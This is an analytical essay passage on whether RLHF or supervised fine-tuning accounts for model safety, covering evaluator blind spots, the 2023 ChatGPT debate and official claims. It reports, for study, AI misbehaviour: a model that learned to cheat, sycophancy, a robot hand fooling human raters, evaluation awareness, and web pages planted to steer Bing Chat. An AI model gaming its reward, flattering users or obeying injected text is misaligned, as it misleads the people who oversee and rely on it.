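The lack of a proven rival to RLHF is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since few developers have published a fair large-scale test of the alternatives. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists several supervised methods whose results were already competitive with RLHF, including training on carefully chosen examples and using a reward model's scores to adjust the ordinary text-prediction objective. A year later, Meta built Llama 3 without online reinforcement learning.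 RLHF's wide use is a fair reason not to drop it casually, but it doesn't show how much RLHF contributes.

### Predicting the next model

Test results describe the model that was tested, but developers also rely on them when they build the next one. Suppose a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests. It may have learned to recognise danger from human comparisons, or it may have copied its refusals from SFT examples written by an earlier, well-behaved model. Both explanations fit the score, but they predict different results if the company replaces those examples with new ones from a specialist coding model. RLHF will probably restore most of the refusals if the model learned them from human comparisons, but many could disappear if it copied them from the old examples.

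The company will test the new model too, so it may well discover the loss, but only after paying for the training run. It may miss a loss that appears only in situations the tests leave out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even a model trained with a "perfect" learning signal can fail in new contexts. For example, some chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. If a model's refusals came mainly from comparisons in English, a developer should expect more trouble in Swahili than if they came from a broader understanding of harm. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiment with a model that had learned to cheat, chat-based safety training improved the model's behavior in conversations but not in agentic work.

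Customers can also change the model after the developer has tested it, and the test results then no longer describe the model in use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that further fine-tuning can remove RLHF safety training fairly easily, and cites research in which fine-tuning weakened safety even though users didn't intend it to.

RLHF also becomes harder to trust as models become more capable. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of passages, even with unlimited time. If a model's honesty depends on labellers noticing falsehoods, it could weaken as tasks get harder to check. Honesty learned from expert demonstrations would depend more on whether experts could still supply good ones. A developer who knows which of these explains the current model's honesty has some idea of what to watch for in the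 next model.

Control studies have a similar weakness, since results from a small model have to be extrapolated. They are also subject to evaluation awareness. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* raises this problem too.

### Choosing which stage to enlarge

The case for control studies is strongest when a developer has to decide where to spend more effort. Suppose a model agrees too readily with users' mistakes, and its developer has the resources to double one part of the training. If labellers' choices reward agreement, collecting twice as many comparisons of the same kind could make the problem worse. If the SFT examples taught the model to give way, the developer should rewrite those instead. Casper and colleagues concluded in 2023 that RLHF had not solved sycophancy and sometimes amplified it, but that it was unclear how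 much RLHF caused it. Testing the finished model can reveal the problem but can't show which remedy would work.

Google DeepMind's plan to work on Gemini's safety at the SFT stage came from comparing SFT-only models with the production versions. Testing only the production versions could not have led to this plan.

It's also possible that RLHF helps mainly by giving the model practice on its own output. During SFT a model continues text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike its training data, where it makes more mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. In the worst case, the total error over T steps grows in proportion to T² instead of T, so compounding could make the error in a 300-token answer 300 times as large. Language models seem able to correct some of their mistakes, so the problem is probably much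 smaller in practice.

If exposure bias explained most of RLHF's benefit, a developer could train the model on more of its own answers with a cheaper grader instead of paying for human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments are evidence that exposure bias isn't the whole explanation. But they compared two kinds of preference training, so they didn't test how much exposure bias contributes to RLHF's advantage over SFT.

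### When tests repeat the labellers' mistakes

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could address by improving RLHF, and fundamental ones, which they could overcome only with a method that is no longer RLHF. Careless labelling is a tractable problem. The fundamental problems include tasks that people can't judge well, answers that mislead them, and disagreements that a single reward function can't represent. A model can also learn the wrong goal even if every reward during training was correct.

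Some of these problems also undermine tests of the finished model. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually evaluate a reward model by training a language model against it and asking people to judge the results. Because human approval is both the training signal and the test, the two are likely to fail in the same cases.

Their example of a flaw in pairwise comparisons shows how this could happen. An evaluator always gives actions of type A a value of 1. They give type B a value of 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlook its merits and give it 0 on the rest. B's average is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those choices would score A higher by 0.41, and training would move a model from B towards A. If similar evaluators then compared the trained model with its predecessor, they would make the same mistake and prefer the trained one.

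Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of towards the object, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference. More viewers shown the same images would also have approved. A camera at a different angle would have exposed the error without a control condition, so an independent measure can matter more than comparing training stages.

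Independent measures are harder to find for language models. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes that safety classifiers, evaluation benchmarks and red-teaming exercises also rely on human judgements. It cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methodology sections give no statistics on annotator agreement. The InstructGPT study and Anthropic's 2022 study are among the exceptions.

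This weakens the argument from defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that RLHF assumes raters recognise good performance and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. If raters fail to recognise some kind of harm, a filter trained on their judgements may miss it too. The earlier calculation treated the two safeguards' failures as independent, so only 1% of dangerous requests got through. If the filter missed exactly the cases that the model got wrong, 10% would. Casper and colleagues recommend safeguards that fail in different ways, but accept that these may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

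### The argument over ChatGPT

In early 2023, AI safety researchers argued online about whether work on RLHF had done more harm than good. One critic thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. If so, safety researchers who developed RLHF had sped up the technology they were worried about.

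A researcher who had led early RLHF work at OpenAI replied that imitation learning worked nearly as well. The researcher argued that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and because the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Supervised training on good dialogues, the researcher thought, would have had a very similar effect. The two eventually came close to agreeing that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2 to 5%, but they did not agree on how much of its success came from RLHF.

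Neither side had a clean comparison. Text-davinci-002 and its RLHF successor, text-davinci-003, seemed only modestly different, but they may have learned from different data. The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had behaved erratically in public and which some people believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Others blamed poor training, because Bing Chat repeated itself in ways that two models without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA, did not. Bing Chat could also search the web, where users planted pages to influence it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what SFT can achieve.

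One participant suggested that SFT and RLHF are about equally good at producing good answers but differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. That could explain why average scores were close while the products seemed so different. Casper and colleagues wrote that RLHF seems to improve average performance but that its effect on worst-case behaviour was unclear. A company deciding whether SFT is enough for a public chatbot would need to compare the two models' rare failures under attack as well as their ordinary answers.

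The OpenAI researcher defended RLHF research mainly on the grounds that researchers should solve basic problems before harder ones, and that more ambitious methods, such as having AI help people judge difficult work, need the same components. This defence didn't depend on RLHF being much better than imitation. The researcher also rejected a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and later added that people overestimate RLHF's practical effect compared with the training that would have replaced it.

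Some critics also worried that RLHF hides problems by training away their symptoms. The researcher answered that people can still train models without RLHF, or have a weak overseer do the training and a stronger one check the results. This is a good answer as long as someone trains and studies those models.

### What official and company documents claim

Companies and public bodies mostly claim less for RLHF than its reputation suggests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, in which OpenAI credits the method directly, and a similar statement from Google that it used RLHF to "further improve" its chatbot Bard. The table compares OpenAI's statement with more recent documents, including a December 2025 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported by CyberScoop.

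| Document | Claim | Subject of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, 2022 | RLHF makes models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned" | The method | Comparisons of GPT-3, SFT and InstructGPT |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | RLHF is "well-established", but human feedback can be inconsistent, flawed or incomplete | The method | An early OpenAI paper on the technique, and two papers on problems with feedback |
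| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | RLHF is the main paradigm, but approval is "a flawed proxy" for beneficial behaviour | The method | Research on human error and bias, and on failures such as sycophancy |
| NCSC warning, 2025 | Language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data | The models, however developers trained them | How models process a prompt |
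| Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Post-training aims at the values in Anthropic's constitution | The whole of post-training | Tests of the finished models, with no breakdown by stage |
| Companies' frontier safety frameworks | Developers will test models and add safeguards as capabilities grow | Mainly the finished model | Commitments to future tests and measures |

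OpenAI made the strongest causal claim, and its announcement included an SFT arm that readers could check it against. The figures support the claim for TruthfulQA but not for made-up information. The two editions of the international report describe RLHF as common practice and discuss its weaknesses more than its benefits. Their term "well-established" refers to how widely developers accept the technique and is not a finding that RLHF makes models safe.

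If the NCSC is right that models can't reliably separate instructions from data, a company shouldn't let an assistant both read untrusted web pages and make payments without approval, however well RLHF performed in a control study. Training can still make attacks less likely to succeed, and the success rates developers report have fallen somewhat.

Casper and colleagues proposed a list of details that companies should disclose about RLHF to the public or to auditors. It covers how they chose the human evaluators, how they checked the quality of the feedback, how they tested the reward model and the finished model, and what failures they expect. The list does not include the same tests on the model as it was just before RLHF. A company that has kept that checkpoint could run them in one more round of testing and publish the scores without revealing its training data or recipe.
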